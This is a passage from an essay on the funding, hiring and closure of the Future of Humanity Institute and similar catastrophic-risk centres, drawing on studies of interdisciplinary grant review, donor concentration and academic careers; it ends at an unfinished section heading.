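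An experiment at an American medical school gives more direct evidence of how reviewers think. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues helped to run a real grant competition for research on endocrine (hormone-related) disease, which they describe in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016). They recruited 142 researchers from the school as reviewers, many from outside that field, and gave each 15 of the 150 proposals at random, which produced 2,130 scores from 1 to 10. Reviewers did not know who had written a proposal or who else was scoring it.

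To measure novelty, a librarian tagged each proposal with standard medical keywords, and the team calculated the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in a database of about 21 million articles. With other features held constant, the most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel. The drop came mainly from the most novel fifth. Among the more conventional proposals, a little extra novelty raised the score.

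A drop of 2.7 points on a 10-point scale would sink almost any proposal, but the estimate depends heavily on the control variables. Boudreau and colleagues could randomise who read a proposal but not how novel it was. When they dropped all the controls, the penalty for novelty shrank to a quarter of a point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They argue that the controls make the comparison fair, and they checked several versions of the analysis. Still, they could not rule out that very novel proposals really are less promising.

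Reviewers in the experiment were also harsher on proposals close to their own expertise, which goes against the usual complaint. This finding is better supported than the other because it comes from the random assignment. Scores from the nearest and most distant reviewers differed by about one point, probably because experts notice more faults. An economist might therefore be severe about the famine project's trade model and rather easy on its climate model. A proposal that spans fields may lose marks for novelty but gain some because each reviewer knows little about most of it. How these effects balance for a project that joins physics to political science is unknown, since all the reviewers were medical researchers at one institution.

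Researchers who cross fields appear to do better in British funding records, which cover 44,419 grants that the research councils awarded between 2006 and 2018. A comparison of 709 pairs of researchers with similar careers up to 2010, one funded by at least two councils and the other by only one, found that those with several funders won more grants, and more money in total, from 2011 to 2018. A related comparison found that such researchers' papers drew fewer citations within five years. The funding result is compatible with the Australian one because the British records leave out rejected proposals, and the researchers who crossed fields may have applied more often.

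Most British research council schemes require the lead applicant to hold a permanent post, and a catastrophic risk centre has few or no such posts. A postdoc who spends three years learning how soot affects harvests usually cannot lead a bid for money to continue the work. Someone with a permanent post has to lead it, and that person's department may want them to do other work.

The penalty also seems to depend on how a funder organises its reviewing. European Cooperation in Science and Technology (COST), which pays for networks where researchers meet and exchange ideas, has no disciplinary panels. It pools all proposals and finds reviewers using up to five research areas named by the applicants. Information Matters' *not the uglier version of anyone giving fair chances to interdisciplinary research* (2022) reports that a wider spread of disciplines made no difference to the score in 1,928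 proposals from 2015 to 2017. But reviewers may accept a mixture of fields more readily in a network than in a laboratory project.

Bias against mixed proposals is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation for the Australian gap, which is moderate. At a success rate of 20.5 per cent, a centre has to write about five proposals for each grant it wins, compared with about seven at 14.7 per cent. Writing two more proposals per grant would have been a significant burden for an institute as small as FHI was in its early years, but would not have forced it to close. The rules about lead councils and permanent posts look like bigger obstacles, because they stop some proposals before anyone reads them.

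### Britain's attempt at a fairer process

UKRI's special scheme was a £65 million pilot for projects that spanned at least two councils. Applicants did not have to find a lead council, and UKRI dropped the written reviews by outside specialists. It recruited about 300 people with experience of interdisciplinary research, from more than 1,300 who applied, and trained them to judge such research. Three of them scored each proposal, and at most stages a panel then discussed the scores.

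Davé and colleagues found that the scores panels agreed on after discussion were generally more spread out than the averages of the first individual scores. Discussion could help a proposal with scores of 9, 7 and 6, which averaging would leave in the middle of the ranking, because it gives a climate scientist and an economist the chance to persuade each other.

The panels' experience also gives some support to the less flattering explanation of the Australian figures, that some of the proposals deserved to fail. In the first round, the panels put about half of the 899 outline proposals they assessed in the lowest band. They told UKRI that many of these only applied a tool from one field, such as AI, to a problem in another, with no real exchange between the two. Some of the Australian proposals may have had the same weakness.

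Demand was far greater than the budget. The first round drew 979 outline proposals and funded 36 projects, a success rate of 3.7 per cent. For the second, UKRI capped how many proposals each university could submit, so universities had to reject some themselves. It then received 576 and funded 32, or 5.6 per cent. Both rates are much lower than the 14.7 per cent that the most mixed proposals could expect in Australia, although an outline takes less work than a full proposal. UKRI funded projects for at most two years and paid only 80 per cent of their full cost.

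The scheme would also have been an awkward fit for the famine project. UKRI divided research into five broad domains and set up panels for each pair. The famine project involves three, so UKRI would have had to choose the nearest pair and look for assessors who could cover the rest. In Davé and colleagues' survey of applicants, which closed before anybody knew the results, only 45 per cent agreed that the process would assess interdisciplinary research fairly. Most of the others were neutral or did not know.

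Davé and colleagues judge the pilot highly effective. Its projects were more interdisciplinary than those of two of the three older schemes they compared it with, and council staff thought several of the pilot's projects would have failed in the ordinary competitions. But UKRI carried out part of the evaluation itself, and nobody put the same proposals through both processes, which would have been a more direct test. UKRI has since closed the scheme and asked a working group what to keep from it.

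Special schemes may not be the best way to get good research across fields. *Interdisciplinary papers supported by disciplinary grants garner deep and broad scientific impact* (Park, Maity and colleagues, 2026) examined about 350,000 grants and found that interdisciplinary papers had more impact when they were funded by discipline-based grants than by interdisciplinary ones. Perhaps people with a strong base in one field are better at borrowing from others, or perhaps stronger researchers win the disciplinary grants. Either way, a centre without a discipline of its own is poorly placed to apply for those grants.

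### What the Future of Humanity Institute lived on

None of the large sources in FHI's accounts is a British research council. Sandberg gives the main amounts:

| Source | Years | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School, first grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million | Starting and running the institute |
| Oxford Martin School, Future of Technology programme | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million | Long-range technological change |
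| A private donor to the same programme | 2012–2014 | £225,000 | Supplement |
| Amlin, a reinsurer | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million | Risks from shared insurance models |
| Other private donors | Before 2016 | £760,000 | Donations |
| Future of Life Institute | 2015 | $1.8 million | AI research |
| European Research Council | After 2014 | €2 million | Decisions under deep uncertainty |
| Open Philanthropy, a foundation | 2017 | £1.6 million | General support |
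| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | £13.3 million | Expansion across FHI's topics |

James Martin, who made money in information technology and founded the Oxford Martin School, gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. The journalist Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, repeats a story from inside FHI that Bostrom got a share of it after sitting next to Martin at a donor dinner. Whether or not the dinner happened, Bostrom had met Martin by then and also made the case for this research to Oxford's development office, a route that would not have required approval from a panel of philosophers.

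The school's first £1.3 million covered seven years, or less than £200,000 a year. Sandberg attributes about 60 per cent of the funding for 2005–2016 to the school, 20 per cent to Amlin and 20 per cent to private donors. The first five rows of the table fit those shares and add up to about £4.4 million. The shares leave out the awards from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2015 and an earlier European Union project, so FHI depended on the school a little less than the shares suggest.

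Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant to FHI was about three times the whole £4.4 million. The donation behind it was then the largest in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. FHI grew to about 40 staff, added a team on biological risks, and funded doctoral students and two-year positions for young researchers. But a large part of the money was still unspent when FHI closed, because the faculty had limited capacity to hire and then froze hiring.

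Sometimes a centre could not use money that a donor was willing to give. During the first wave of Covid-19, the FHI researcher Jan Kulveit led a forecasting project and wanted to extend it to medium-range forecasts for the whole world, and a philanthropic funder offered to pay. According to Ough, accepting the grant proved too difficult for the university, partly because Kulveit would have used it to hire outside software engineers, and the extension never happened.

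### How restricted money bent the research

Before Open Philanthropy, much of FHI's money was for work on specific topics. Its first major project, from 2006 to 2008, was a European Union study of the ethics of human enhancement, in which the Oxford team looked at ways to improve memory, attention and other mental abilities. Sandberg writes that the staff tried to produce what the project required while keeping a protected space for the questions they cared about. Around 2010 they began to wind down their work on enhancement because they thought it mattered much less than catastrophic risks or AI. Academic and public interest in enhancement was still strong, so an institute funded entirely by academic grants would have had good reason to continue.

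In a comment at the time on the web forum LessWrong, which Sandberg quotes, FHI blamed its scattered output on a lack of unrestricted money and of any guarantee of future funding. Without enough private donors, it wrote, "we have to chase academic funding pots", which forced it into less relevant work. It worried that donors would then see that work and decide not to give. A small centre can get stuck in this cycle, taking restricted grants because it has no general money, then looking less deserving of general money because of the work those grants funded.

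Between November 2005 and July 2007, FHI produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books. Sandberg concedes that a fair amount of this research may have been done to satisfy grants.

The Amlin project is the most interesting case because the topic was worth studying even though FHI didn't choose it. Amlin was a reinsurer, a company that insures other insurers. Insurers use complex catastrophe models to estimate their losses from hurricanes and earthquakes, and most of the industry relies on the same leading models. Amlin wanted to know whether relying on the same models could cause a collapse like the financial crisis of 2007–2008. A mistake in a shared model leaves all the insurers that use it short of money after the same disaster, whereas separate models might limit the ruin to one company.

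This resembles the weakness in research on nuclear famine, where several studies rest on the same few simulations. FHI studied the biases and group behaviour involved, and in 2015 the project produced a scoring system for systemic risk. Sandberg believes the project was the first collaboration with industry in the history of Oxford's philosophy department. It brought in £0.9 million, about a fifth of FHI's listed income up to 2016. Even so, Sandberg calls it "not a natural fit", and FHI later passed the work to a collaboration with Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking. Ough describes the research as an obligation that came with the money, though one Sandberg managed to find fascinating.

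Other restricted grants did less to change the direction of research. The European Research Council paid FHI to look for a better guide to decisions under radical uncertainty than the precautionary principle, a central topic in catastrophic risk. The Martin School's programme on future technology led Carl Frey and Michael Osborne to develop a new method for estimating which jobs machines might take over, and to the widely cited figure of 47 per cent of jobs at risk. Few would consider that work wasted, although it was not closely related to human extinction.

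Funders have reasons to restrict how their money is spent. Amlin's shareholders had no obvious interest in the long-term future of humanity, and a public funder has to explain to taxpayers what it bought. The donors most willing to let a centre spend freely are the few who already share its aims. FHI got its freedom from Open Philanthropy, which Sandberg describes as aligned with FHI's mission, but it came to depend on that one foundation. At the exchange rates of the time, Open Philanthropy's two grants make up about two-thirds of all the money in the table.

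### A few large donors

The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX showed how quickly a major donor can disappear. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money. He planned to give huge sums to longtermist causes, which aim to protect the distant future. In February 2022, FTX's charitable arm, the Future Fund, announced that it hoped to give away at least $100 million that year, nearly four times the combined total of FHI's listed sources before 2016 and both Open Philanthropy grants.

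Ough writes that one summer every other person in FHI's building seemed to be travelling between Oxford and the Bahamas, where Bankman-Fried lived. Toby Ord was apparently one of the few reluctant to get involved. By November FTX was bankrupt. The Future Fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its promised grants. Recipients who already had their money risked losing it, because a bankruptcy court can sometimes recover payments a company made before it failed. A US court later sent Bankman-Fried to prison for fraud.

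FTX is not among the major funders that Sandberg names, so FHI may have lost little or no money directly. But Ough writes that Bankman-Fried's deceit damaged FHI's reputation, along with that of the rest of effective altruism. Elon Musk had caused a milder problem. Ough calls his donation the first major funding for work on AI safety, but his enthusiasm later became a risk to FHI's reputation. It is much harder for a centre to disown a donor who pays for most of the field than one of fifty middling donors.

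Two of the most important donors today are Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The Survival and Flourishing Fund mainly organises the giving of Jaan Tallinn, who also co-founded FLI and the Cambridge centre, CSER.

Concentrated giving has advantages for work across disciplines. A foundation with its own staff does not need to decide which department a proposal belongs to. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has also tried asking several advisers how much good they think more money would do at each applicant, then using an algorithm to turn their answers into a suggested division of the budget. The fund designed this method to favour projects that at least one adviser is excited about over projects that everybody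 mildly likes. The imaginary famine proposal, with its scores of 9, 7 and 6, would probably do better there than at a research council.

The few people who choose the advisers and set the budgets can redirect a whole field by changing their minds. Researchers know this, and it probably sometimes affects what they study or which donors they criticise in public.

### The shift towards AI and the donors' case for it

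Both donors now give more to work on AI than to any other catastrophic risk. FHI's funding shifted the same way. Until about 2010, its grants paid for research on human enhancement and broad questions about the future. FLI's awards in 2015 came from a programme for AI research, and Open Philanthropy classified its 2017 general support for FHI under risks from advanced AI. Around the same time, the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research, gave £10 million for a new centre on the future of intelligence, led from Cambridge with FHI as a partner. FHI's group on the governance of AI, which started in 2017, grew into its largest team.

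Other hazards still have some support. Coefficient Giving has a large programme on pandemics, and under its old name it helped pay for the famine study by Xia and colleagues.

The donors' case starts from the size of the risks. Three FHI researchers calculated from humanity's long survival that the chance of a natural hazard ending the species in any given year must be small. Most of the danger therefore comes from human activity. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and 1 in 10,000 from all natural causes together. If a million pounds would cut any of these risks by the same proportion, then on Ord's figures spending it on AI would prevent about a hundred times as much risk as spending it on nuclear war.

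Hardly anyone worked on AI safety when FHI took it up, whereas scientists had studied nuclear winter since the early 1980s and governments had spent decades on arms control. The first few million pounds for AI safety could therefore pay for the most obvious projects. Donors who expect very capable AI soon also have a reason to spend now, because research finished after the systems are built may be too late to help. Bostrom told Ough that urgency was why he wrote about the dangers of superintelligence before its possible benefits.

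For anyone who accepts Ord's estimates, this is a strong case. But they are one philosopher's judgements, however careful, and there is no record of past extinctions to check them against. They also cover only existential risk. Rivers and colleagues cite a chance of nuclear war of about 1 per cent a year, which would make at least one such war in a century more likely than not (about 63 per cent, if the yearly risk stayed the same). Ord's figure is much lower because he thinks humanity would very probably survive and recover. A donor who mainly wants to prevent the deaths of a billion people should therefore give nuclear war far more weight than a donor who mainly wants to prevent extinction. The argument over definitions can greatly affect a centre's budget, even though it hardly changes the centre's list of hazards.

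The claim that AI is neglected also weakens as AI work receives more money. If the best projects on AI already have funding and the best projects on emergency food do not, the next million pounds might do more good on food, even if AI is by far the larger risk. The right comparison is between the best projects still without funding, and making it requires people who understand each hazard.

A donor who has already settled on AI has little reason to pay for a general centre, but FHI's history suggests that refusing could be a mistake. In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risks in general, and the chapter on AI grew until it became a book of its own, *Superintelligence*. FHI had no major grant for AI safety at the time, because nobody was offering one. It had a modest sum from the Martin School to look broadly at the future. Sandberg's advice after nineteen years is that long-term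 money with few restrictions on topic is worth more than a large amount.

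## How the centres recruit and keep researchers

A centre with plenty of unrestricted money still has to create jobs with it, and a centre inside a university has to fill those jobs under its host faculty's rules. Suppose a British centre has the money for its famine project and needs somebody to connect the crop model to the trade model. The best candidate has a doctorate in crop science, has taught herself to run climate models, and has written one paper on grain exports with an economist. She has published a little less than most crop scientists her age, and few economists have heard of her.

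### The advertisement

University job advertisements usually ask for a doctorate in a particular subject or a closely related one. At a centre hosted by a philosophy faculty, as FHI was, that requirement would probably exclude a crop scientist. She could apply if the advertisement were very broad, but so could many people who have only ever worked in one field.

Sandberg writes that interest was high whenever FHI announced a job, but that staff often found the candidates too focused on narrow topics and too uninterested in linking their research to anyone else's. Bostrom told Ough that he wanted "brainpower especially", plus a willingness to work in areas that had no clear methodology yet. That is hard to ask for in an advertisement, and a list of publications gives little evidence of it.

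Narrow applicants are roughly what one should expect from the way universities train people. In *Slow convergence*, Berkes, Marion and colleagues (2024) followed 154,021 people who earned biomedical doctorates between 1970 and 2013. They scored each paper by the share of its references outside its main discipline. New researchers consistently scored lower than those already in the field. Students of interdisciplinary supervisors tended to do more interdisciplinary work, even in papers they wrote without the supervisor, although some may have chosen the supervisor because of the supervisor's interdisciplinary work.

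Changing subject early in a career also has disadvantages. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) examined all 171,347 applications to doctoral programmes at a large American university from 2013 to 2023, 38.5 per cent of which came from applicants changing subject. After allowing for grades, test scores and other features of the applicant, a move of average distance was associated with a chance of admission 0.8 percentage points lower, against an overall rate of 15 per cent. This penalty is small, about the same as that for a grade average 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale. But those who changed subject and were admitted also took longer to finish, and their early papers were no more numerous or more cited than other students'. A reference from somebody in the new field seemed to remove about three-quarters of the admissions penalty, though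 this result was not statistically significant on the main measure.

### The panel

Ough writes that, in its early days, FHI hired Sandberg after an interview in which he explained some neuroscience to the philosophy staff on the panel and mentioned that he could also design websites. The crop scientist would similarly have to explain her work to a panel that could not easily judge the quality of her crop model.

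The largest study of this step covers American universities. Zheng, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Interdisciplinary PhDs face barriers to top university placement within their disciplines*, looked at 32,977 people who earned doctorates between 2005 and 2018 and then got their first tenure-track post, the kind that can become permanent. The team scored the papers each person wrote around the time of the doctorate, using a standard index:

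score = 1 − Σ (similarity of field i and field j × share of references in i × share of references in j)

The sum runs over every pair of fields, including each field paired with itself, which has a similarity of 1. Suppose half of a paper's references are in crop science and half in economics, and the similarity between the two is 0.1. The score is then 0.45. If the second field is soil science, with a similarity of 0.8, the score is only 0.10. (The similarities here are invented.)

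In four of the five broad areas that Zheng and colleagues studied, a score higher by 0.1 went with 10.5 to 13.1 per cent lower odds of a post at a top 5 per cent university. For someone with a 10 per cent chance of such a post, that means a chance of about 9 per cent. Mathematics and computing showed no clear effect. The penalty weakened as they widened the definition of a top university, so it may be a particular problem for centres at places like Oxford and Cambridge, if British universities hire in the same way.

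The top universities probably preferred narrower recruits because they fitted in better. Existing staff there did less interdisciplinary work than staff elsewhere, and the narrower recruits' research was closer to theirs. A panel that wants a colleague it can talk to, and whose work it can judge, may choose the narrower candidate without disliking interdisciplinary research. The preference also disadvantages women more than men, because women had a higher average interdisciplinarity score (0.45 against 0.41). When Zheng and colleagues adjusted for this and other differences, women were more likely than men to get top posts in two of the five areas.

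FHI had the most trouble hiring senior people. Sandberg writes that senior hires with a home discipline outside philosophy were "nearly impossible to arrange". He does not explain why, but a philosophy faculty has little use for a senior agronomist, and an agriculture department has little reason to employ one who will work on somebody else's project. This seems to me the hiring constraint that most damages research across disciplines. A young crop scientist can join a centre full of philosophers, but if it has no senior crop scientist, she has no colleague there who can tell her that her yield figures look wrong.

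The university's rules also made it very hard to hire anyone without a conventional academic background, which in practice meant postdocs from elite universities. Sandberg says this counted against minorities and in some cases practically blocked FHI from hiring people from under-represented groups. He advises anyone starting a similar institute to avoid such requirements.

However, a director who picks freely will tend to pick people who share the director's outlook, and an outsider on the panel, such as a sceptical philosopher, is some protection against that. Bostrom and Sandberg, for example, had both belonged to the Extropians, an online community of people who want to improve human biology radically, though Sandberg was an excellent hire. The ideal panel for the famine post would also include a crop scientist and an economist.

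### Pay and rival employers

If the panel approves a candidate, the university's pay scale largely determines the salary. According to Ough, FHI had to pay new hires within Oxford's pay structure however much its donors gave. So a centre with £13 million could create more posts but had little room to outbid another employer for a particular person.

This matters most for research on AI, where the other employers include some very rich companies. Jan Leike worked at FHI, helped to create a method that companies now use to train language models from people's feedback, led alignment research at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic. Stuart Armstrong left to co-found a start-up that is trying to build safe AI. Ough reports that people who came through FHI now work at the leading commercial laboratories, in think tanks and in government agencies. One cannot tell from these individual careers how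 many people left because of pay, or how many would have stayed if FHI had survived. But moves to companies are to be expected when a university offers temporary posts on a fixed pay scale and companies want the same skills.

Fewer wealthy employers compete for crop scientists than for AI researchers. A crop scientist's alternatives are probably an ordinary department, a government laboratory or a small non-profit such as ALLFED. A centre that studies several hazards may therefore find it easiest to keep staff who work on the topics donors like least, and hardest to keep those who work on AI, even though it has the most money to hire for AI.

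FHI could offer researchers freedom from teaching and, over time, less pressure to publish in the usual academic journals. Bostrom compared the staff to jewels and wanted to build an organisation around them with as few distractions as possible. FHI also appealed to administrators, some of whom could have earned far more in business. Carrick Flynn arrived with a law degree from Yale and volunteered for what Bostrom calls "the lowest-level office tasks". Tanya Singh sometimes worked 21 or 22 hours a day for weeks at a time. A centre that needs its administrators to work such hours has too few of them. Sandberg says the most successful operations staff usually joined in the research discussions and helped to write papers, so he sensibly recommends hiring curious people for these jobs too.

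### Two or three years

FHI's contracts ran for two or three years. Sandberg defends this by saying that firing people is "basically impossible" within the university, so FHI could take a chance on somebody who might not work out only if the contract was short. He estimates that FHI offered an extension to about 30 per cent of the people it hired. He thinks the short contracts also selected people who loved the work over careerists.

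The case for a short first contract is fairly strong. Even if advertisements and interviews cannot identify people who are good at linking fields, working with them for two years probably can. A mistaken permanent appointment could last for decades. A centre funded by grants often cannot honestly promise anything longer than a short contract. FHI, for example, began with three years of funding.

A centre that extends 30 per cent of its contracts has to hire often. If a team has 20 researchers on contracts of two and a half years, each with a 30 per cent chance of renewal every time, they stay for about three and a half years on average. The centre then has to make five or six appointments a year to remain the same size. Each appointment has to go through the host faculty, so a hiring freeze like the one Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy imposed in 2020 will shrink such a team quickly.

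Short contracts also suit interdisciplinary work badly, because it is slow. *Prominent but Less Productive* (Leahey, Beckman and Stanko, 2015), a draft of an article published in 2017, covers 854 scientists at 52 American university research centres with industrial partners. It scores about 32,000 of the scientists' papers for interdisciplinarity, using an index like Zheng's. Other things being equal, a scientist more interdisciplinary than 80 per cent of the sample had 24 papers and 297 citations, while one more interdisciplinary than only 20 per cent had 26 papers and 253 citations. However, scientists who write fewer papers also have fewer to be cited, and once Leahey and colleagues included this indirect effect, the overall effect of interdisciplinarity on citations was negative.

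A gap of two papers over a career is small, but its causes matter to a centre. Peer review does not seem to be the main one, since among 711 articles in two journals, the more interdisciplinary ones spent no longer under review. In a small survey covering 68 papers, scientists on the more interdisciplinary projects reported somewhat worse communication and more trouble generating ideas, though the differences were at best marginally significant. In *Interdisciplinary research may lead to increased visibility but also depresses scholarly productivity*, Leahey (2017) draws the same conclusion from the published version, attributing most of the lost productivity to planning, coordinating and doing the research.

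Working again with the same people reduced the penalty for interdisciplinary work. But when Leahey and colleagues compared papers from the five years before and after a research centre's founding, the penalty was no lower afterwards. If that holds for catastrophic risk, putting a crop scientist and an economist in the same building will not help much by itself. They need time to learn how to work together, which may take about as long as a two-year contract lasts.

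Not everyone can accept such a contract. Someone with savings and no children can move to an expensive city for two years with a 30 per cent chance of staying, but someone who supports a family, or whose right to live in the country depends on the job, may not apply even if they love the work just as much. Sandberg's filter for devotion is therefore partly a filter for financial security, and FHI had no way to count the good candidates who never applied. Volunteering for office work, as Flynn did, is even harder for anyone who needs a wage.

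On balance, the defence of short contracts works for the first contract but not for later ones. By then the centre knows how good the researcher is, so it gives up little by offering five years instead of two, provided it has the money. Longer contracts would keep the experienced pairs together and give them a reason to start projects that outlast a single grant.

### The next job

Going by FHI's figures, the crop scientist will probably be looking for work again within three years. If she applies to a crop science department, the panel will compare her with people who spent those years writing crop science papers, so the freedom from academic publishing that made the centre attractive could count against her.

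The biomedical study by Berkes and colleagues gives the most worrying evidence about how long interdisciplinary careers last. It sorted researchers by how interdisciplinary their work was around the time of the doctorate, and counted a career as over after five years without a publication. Half of the most interdisciplinary 1 per cent had stopped publishing by the eighth year. In the broad middle, between the 10th and 75th percentiles counting from the top, it took more than 20 years for half to stop. The least interdisciplinary quarter also left sooner than the middle, so some breadth appears to be good for a career.

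Researchers who stop publishing have not necessarily failed. A biologist who leaves a university to write pandemic policy for a government would count as an early exit in these data, though a catastrophic risk centre might consider her a success. But most exits came when people were seeking faculty posts or nearing a tenure decision, and those who stayed tended to become less interdisciplinary, especially in the first few years. Both patterns suggest that many researchers were responding to pressure.

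Moving into a new department may be easier than returning to the old one. In the American hiring data, the penalty for interdisciplinary work at top universities fell mainly on people who stayed in the field of their doctorate. Those who changed field faced little or no penalty, and top universities hired a larger share of such people than other universities did. An economics department that wants someone who understands harvests might value the crop scientist more than a crop science department would.

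She would then have to succeed in economics. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers' work tends to do worse when they move away from what they did before, across fields and career stages. According to a summary by Nature Asia, the study used 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 and 1.7 million American patents. The further researchers moved, the less often others cited the new work, the harder it was to publish, and the less likely it was to be among the most cited 5 per cent. The pattern persisted during Covid-19. Papers on the pandemic generally had a high impact because everybody wanted information, but the impact fell sharply the further an author had moved from their earlier work. A centre that asks its staff to switch to whichever hazard looks most urgent should expect some of the same effects.

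This is compatible with Leahey's finding that interdisciplinary papers are cited more, since combining fields one knows is different from leaving them. Leahey's finding that interdisciplinary researchers publish less is harder to reconcile with Zheng and colleagues' finding that the more interdisciplinary recruits published more over the ten years after their doctorates. In biology and health at top universities, an interdisciplinarity score 0.1 higher was associated with 0.74 more papers by the tenth year. One likely explanation is selection, because Zheng's data contain only people who got faculty posts. If hiring panels are harder on interdisciplinary candidates, those who are hired will be unusually good. The figures therefore do not show that an average interdisciplinary researcher will publish more than her colleagues.

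The safest route seems to be to become established in one discipline and broaden later, as many biomedical researchers did. Starting narrow seems to do little harm to the quality of later work. Among researchers who began narrow, a paper whose references were all outside its discipline was 11.1 percentage points less likely to be in the least cited quarter than one whose references were all inside it. The difference was 12.5 points for those who began broad. Broadening still takes effort. In *Outcomes and Impacts of Interdisciplinary Research*, Leahey describes interviews with 18 scholars who had won fellowships to train in a second field, and who said the work took more time and commitment. These scholars already had tenure, so a few slow years didn't threaten their jobs. A centre staffed by postdocs asks people to take the same risk early in their careers, without that security.

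### Training people for the work

FHI eventually tried to train the kind of researchers it could not recruit. In 2018 it started the Research Scholars Programme, led by the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt. The programme gave promising young researchers two years at the institute to learn from the people there and contribute to their work. Two of the scholars helped the alignment researcher Owain Evans create a test of whether language models give truthful answers, and major developers still use it. FHI also ran a summer programme for undergraduates.

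In the same year FHI began to fund doctoral students elsewhere in Oxford whose research was close to its own. They came from law, engineering, computer science, clinical medicine and zoology, among other subjects. A zoologist could join FHI's discussions and still earn a doctorate that a zoology department would recognise. The scheme also brought in people from disciplines in which the philosophy faculty would have struggled to hire. FHI closed six years later, so there was little time to see whether the students could combine its research with work in their own disciplines for a whole career.

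The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge now offers training through a master's course, the MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience, which it announced with an intake in October 2025. The course takes nine months full time or 21 months part time. According to Prospects' course listing, *Global Risk and Resilience*, applicants may come from any academic background, but the centre's *Application Guide* asks for a first-class degree with some content related to global risk, or an explanation of why the applicant is suitable without one. Applicants also submit two writing samples, along with a statement of interest and a research proposal of up to 500 words. The university prefers samples about global risk but accepts them on any subject, presumably because few undergraduates have had a chance to write about it.

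The course's two core modules cover the fundamentals and the frontiers of global risk and resilience. According to the University of Cambridge, students get at least 48 hours of seminars and ten hours of individual supervision, including six for a dissertation. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Course Content* describes an earlier version with at least two elective modules and a group exercise in which students explore possible futures and then evaluate the method. The university also wants students to learn how policy is made and to recognise irresponsible research on extreme risks.

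Forty-eight hours of seminars can teach a philosopher what a climate scientist would need to know from an economist, though not enough to become a climate scientist. That is close to what FHI found missing in its applicants. Since the course takes less than a year and normally follows a degree in another subject, a student also loses little by taking it if the next employer wants a specialist. The first full-time students would have finished only in the summer of 2026, so it is too early to judge much about the course from their careers.

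Cambridge's doctorate in the same subject, which is recruiting for October 2027, is a bigger risk for students. They spend three or four years on a project with the centre and attend its weekly seminars, where they present unfinished work to people from other fields (University of Cambridge guidance expects them to present every year). They will get broader supervision than a single department could easily provide, but the American evidence suggests that a department of crop science or economics may hesitate to hire someone with a doctorate in global risk and resilience. The University of Cambridge says the degree prepares people for academic posts, and also lists international organisations, governments, charities and consultancies as likely employers. The broad doctorate may be the better choice for students who want to work outside universities, but those who hope for an academic career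 would probably be safer with FHI's old arrangement, a doctorate in an established discipline and a desk at the centre.

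## Why Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute

Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) on 16 April 2024. FHI's host, the Faculty of Philosophy, had barred it from hiring or raising funds since 2020. A lack of money was not the cause of the closure, because much of Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant was still unspent.

Nearly everything known about how this happened comes from FHI's side. Sandberg worked there from 2006 until it closed, and Ough interviewed Bostrom and several former staff. The chair of the philosophy faculty declined to comment, and the university answered Ough's detailed questions with a three-sentence statement. The main events are fairly well established, but accounts of the faculty's motives are mostly guesses by people it had frustrated.

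### From three researchers to forty staff

Oxford's philosophy faculty was a sensible home for FHI in 2005 because Bostrom already worked there and the institute's first large project was on the ethics of human enhancement. In its early years FHI shared offices with the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, another Oxford centre with similar interests.

FHI also had supporters outside the faculty. The Oxford Martin School, which paid most of its early costs, was itself trying to overcome the divisions between Oxford's faculties and colleges, and James Martin argued for FHI whenever he visited. Martin died in 2013. By 2018 FHI's main funder was an American foundation, so fewer people inside Oxford probably had a reason to defend the institute.

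At its peak, just before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff, plus interns, summer fellows and visitors. Sandberg remembers research meetings where people had to stand. Ough writes that FHI had become larger than the philosophy faculty that housed it (though this must depend on who is counted) and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. The faculty was now responsible for people who worked on pandemics and machine learning.

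### 308 emails

FHI's staff had a joke unit of work, "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails. That was how many it took to get a small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Carrick Flynn, the FHI administrator who handled the grant, confirmed the figure in an online discussion of Sandberg's report. At five minutes an email, that is about 26 hours of work. Nobody has published the emails, so it is unclear how many the faculty's rules required and how many came from mistakes at FHI's end.

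Hiring was also slow. Bostrom wanted to recruit quickly, work with companies and charities, and hold conferences without taking everything through the university's administration. In *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, a book about people who work on catastrophic risks, he tells Ough (2025) that the faculty was used to appointing someone to teach ancient philosophy and replacing them when they retired 40 years later. A former member of Bostrom's team says in the book that FHI once lost a recruit because the faculty moved too slowly.

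The faculty had its own complaints. FHI's staff used Gmail instead of the university's Outlook accounts and travelled without filling in risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, and the faculty had to pay the monthly charges. These were minor problems, but the rules had a purpose. The university employed FHI's staff, so it might have to answer for what happened to them abroad and to the data in their emails.

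The friction probably did the most harm during Covid-19, when the university could not accept the grant to extend Jan Kulveit's forecasting project. The project was already providing analysis for officials in several governments and reaching 10,000 users a day. Kulveit told Ough that the crisis and the processing of grants ran on different timescales, and he began to worry that the same would be true of other risks FHI studied. A wave of infection can pass in a few months. A centre meant to help in emergencies must be able to accept money and hire people within weeks, which a philosophy faculty rarely needs to do.

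Some of FHI's staff anticipated the danger in 2019, when they listed threats to the institute's existence in a shared document and voted on them. Many named administrative obstacles, including a hiring freeze. Ten people also voted for the risk that too much of FHI's research would stay in private documents and so have little wider impact.

### The freeze and the resignation letter

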